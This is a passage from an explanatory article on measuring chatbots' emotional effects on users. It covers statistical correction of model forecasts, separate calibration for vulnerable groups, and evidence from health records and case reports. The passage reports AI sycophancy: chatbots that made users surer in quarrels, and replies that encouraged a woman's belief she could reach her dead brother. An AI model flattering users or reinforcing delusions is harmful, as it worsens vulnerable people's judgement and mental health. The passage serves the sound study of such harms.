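- The measured users must be a random sample. Suppose a reply leaves a fifth of users with 2 points of distress and the rest with none, so the true average is 0.4. If half of the upset users close the window without answering, the average among those who answer is only 0.22.
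- The forecasts and the measurements must concern the same outcome. If the model forecasts distress just after reading and users report it the next morning, the apparent error includes however much the feeling faded overnight.
- The sample must come from the population the developer wants to know about. A correction based on adults may be wrong for teenagers, and one based on last year's chatbot may be wrong for this year's.

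The model also must not have seen the users' answers before making its forecasts, or its errors will be smaller in the sample than elsewhere.

Subtracting the full error can make the estimate less precise if the forecasts are poor. If forecasts and measurements vary equally, it helps only when they correlate above about .5. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a version that gives weak forecasts less influence:

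$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average measurement, $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast, and $\lambda$ sets how much the forecasts count. The estimate is 0.4, as before, if $\lambda$ is 1, and it is 0.3 if $\lambda$ is 0. When there are far more forecasts than measurements, the best value of $\lambda$ is close to the calibration slope, so forecasts that exaggerate differences count for less.

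Adding model forecasts to measured data usually improves the estimate only modestly. GPT-4o's estimates of users' empathy ratings in *SENSE-7* correlated .37 with the real ratings. With forecasts that good, measuring 100 users would give about as precise an estimate as measuring 116 without forecasts. Hullman and colleagues report similar gains in practice. In one study, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. They also ask whether researchers still need the forecasts once they have measured enough people to estimate the forecasts' error well. Often they won't, although a developer who already has the forecasts can use them at little extra cost.

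The same correction works for harm benchmarks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from model judges. The meaning of the corrected score depends on who supplied the measurements. If clinicians label the random sample, the score estimates how clinicians would have labelled all the replies, including any mistakes they share about users' feelings.

### Correcting the estimated effect of a reply

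So far, the correction estimates how distressed users are after a reply. To estimate the reply's emotional impact, researchers also need a comparison group. In van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, the solution is to randomly assign people to two conditions and correct the forecasts separately in each. One of their estimators is

$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{f_1 - f_0} + (\bar{y}_1 - \bar{f}_1) - (\bar{y}_0 - \bar{f}_0)$$

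The first term is the average predicted impact among people for whom researchers have only forecasts. The other terms are the average errors among measured people who received the tested reply (1) and among those who received the control reply (0).

Suppose a model predicts that a reply will leave users 0.5 points less distressed than a control reply. In the measured sample, it forecast 2.3 points of distress after the tested reply, and users reported 1.9. After the control reply, it forecast 2.8 and users reported 2.1. The corrected impact is

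$$-0.5 + (1.9 - 2.3) - (2.1 - 2.8) = -0.2$$

The reply comforts users, but less than half as much as predicted, because the model overestimated distress more after the control reply. If it had overestimated distress equally in both groups, the errors would have cancelled out and the predicted impact would have been correct. The direct test of self-forecasting proposed earlier would provide the data for this calculation.

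In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka show that such estimates are unbiased for the average effect even in small samples, under conditions like those above. In their example, the budget is $5,000, a human answer costs $5, and a prediction costs one cent. Spending everything on measuring 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060. Measuring 970 people and adding predictions for 7,500 others lowers it to 0.043, which would otherwise require measuring about 1,900 people. However, the predictions are simulated and correlate roughly .6 to .8 with people's answers, so a developer with weaker predictions should expect a much smaller gain.

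### Why vulnerable users need their own correction

A forecast corrected to match the average can still be far off for some users. Suppose 5% of users have a strong fear of rejection, and a reply leaves them with 2.3 points of distress and everyone else with 0.3. The average is 0.4, the same as the corrected estimate in the first example. If the model forecast 1.2 for everyone and the developer subtracts 0.8, each forecast becomes 0.4. The error shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1 for most users, but it grows from 1.1 to 1.9 for the vulnerable ones, and a developer relying on the new forecast would expect them to be fine.

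Errors of this kind are likely, because models don't predict all groups equally well. Hullman and colleagues review evidence that predictions can be less accurate for older people and historically disadvantaged groups. They also show that small errors can seriously distort a comparison between groups if the errors differ by group.

The remedy is to measure the vulnerable group separately. A random sample of 100 users would include only about five of them, too few to estimate their average error. The developer could instead measure 100 vulnerable users and 100 others, correct each group's forecasts using that group's average error, and weight the groups by their actual shares of the user population when calculating the overall average. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a judge's errors to average zero within a group at every level of the judge's confidence.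 Without this requirement, a judge could overestimate mild reactions and underestimate severe ones and still look unbiased for the group.

This only works for groups the developer can identify, and a user may not mention her fear of rejection.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a randomised experiment, however large, usually can't reveal how many people a change makes worse off, because nobody experiences both conditions. Suppose 70% of users feel calm after the old reply and 80% after a new one. The new reply may have helped 10% and hurt nobody, or it may have helped 30% and hurt 20%. It can't have hurt more than 20%, because only 20% of users aren't calm after it.

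Measuring groups separately can narrow this range. Suppose that among a vulnerable fifth of users, the share who feel calm falls from 70% to 50%, while among the rest it rises from 70% to 87.5%. The overall figures are still 70% and 80%, so a developer who looked only at them would have released the new reply as an improvement. But the new reply hurt at least 20% of the vulnerable group, or 4% of all users, so the range is now 4% to 20%.

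A benchmark that claims to predict distress should therefore report more than a mean score:

- the measured difference from a comparison reply, with its margin of error and the share of invited users who answered;
- the same result for each vulnerable group, with the number of people measured;
- the share of users whose distress rose by at least a point, next to the same share after the comparison reply, since some ratings rise by chance;
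- the possible range for the share of users made worse off;
- the calibration slope of the forecasts;
- for longer conversations, when problems first appeared and whether the chatbot corrected them.

### Which harms researchers can test

An experiment is easiest to justify when the worst likely result is mild and temporary, participants can stop at any time, and researchers have no good reason to think any of the conditions is dangerous.

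| Possible harm | Suitable evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief distress after a clumsy reply | Randomised experiment | Misses later effects |
| Too much certainty in a quarrel | Randomised experiment | Result depends on the comparison |
| Loneliness or dependence | Randomised trial over weeks, with monitoring | Excludes many high-risk users |
| Worsened delusions or mania | Health records and donated transcripts | Cause is hard to establish |
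| Suicide or serious self-harm | Surveillance and case studies | Rare and often unrecorded |

Experiments can test more than momentary feelings. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes a study in *Science* in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. According to the study, sycophancy made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Tappin writes in the title that whether chatbots are harmful or beneficial depends on "what would've happened otherwise". The study compared two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better by talking to a friend or to nobody.

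Vulnerable people can take part in some experiments too. Clinicians may disagree about whether a chatbot should end a conversation about suicide at once or stay with the user until a crisis worker takes over. A supervised comparison of the two policies could then be ethical and help future users. Morrin and colleagues suggest testing such policies, and different levels of sycophancy, under clinical supervision.

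Safeguards make these studies possible but limit what they show. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports a small trial of a therapy chatbot in which therapists could monitor the exchanges and the system flagged any mention of self-harm for human follow-up. Nobody reported feeling worse because of the chatbot. The paper also mentions a trial with hospital patients that had no incidents but excluded high-risk people, such as those with active psychosis.

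For such people, researchers have to look for harm that has already happened. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a Danish team searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 38 whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse. Those 38 are 0.07% of the patients, but that isn't a rate of harm, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and clinicians record only what they hear about and consider relevant. The study also can't show that chatbots caused the deterioration.

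*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US. Of 73 patients with psychosis whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI, raters judged that 28 had experienced "AI psychosis", and 17 of those were in their first psychotic episode. Most of these cases date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as more sycophantic. But chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians had more reason to ask about it, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o was responsible.

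A single case can provide detail that records lack. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her psychiatrists could read her chat logs, which contain replies that encouraged the belief. She had also slept badly and was taking prescription stimulants. Her psychosis returned after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily, so the relapse has at least three possible causes.

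Heavy chatbot use might cause psychosis, worsen an illness that was already developing, or be an early symptom of it. Dated chat logs from many patients could help separate these explanations. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records (UCSF, 2026). If patients' sleep and thinking usually deteriorated before their chatbot use increased, it would be more likely that heavy use is an early symptom. If the chatbot use came first, researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a bereavement that led to both the illness and the heavy use.
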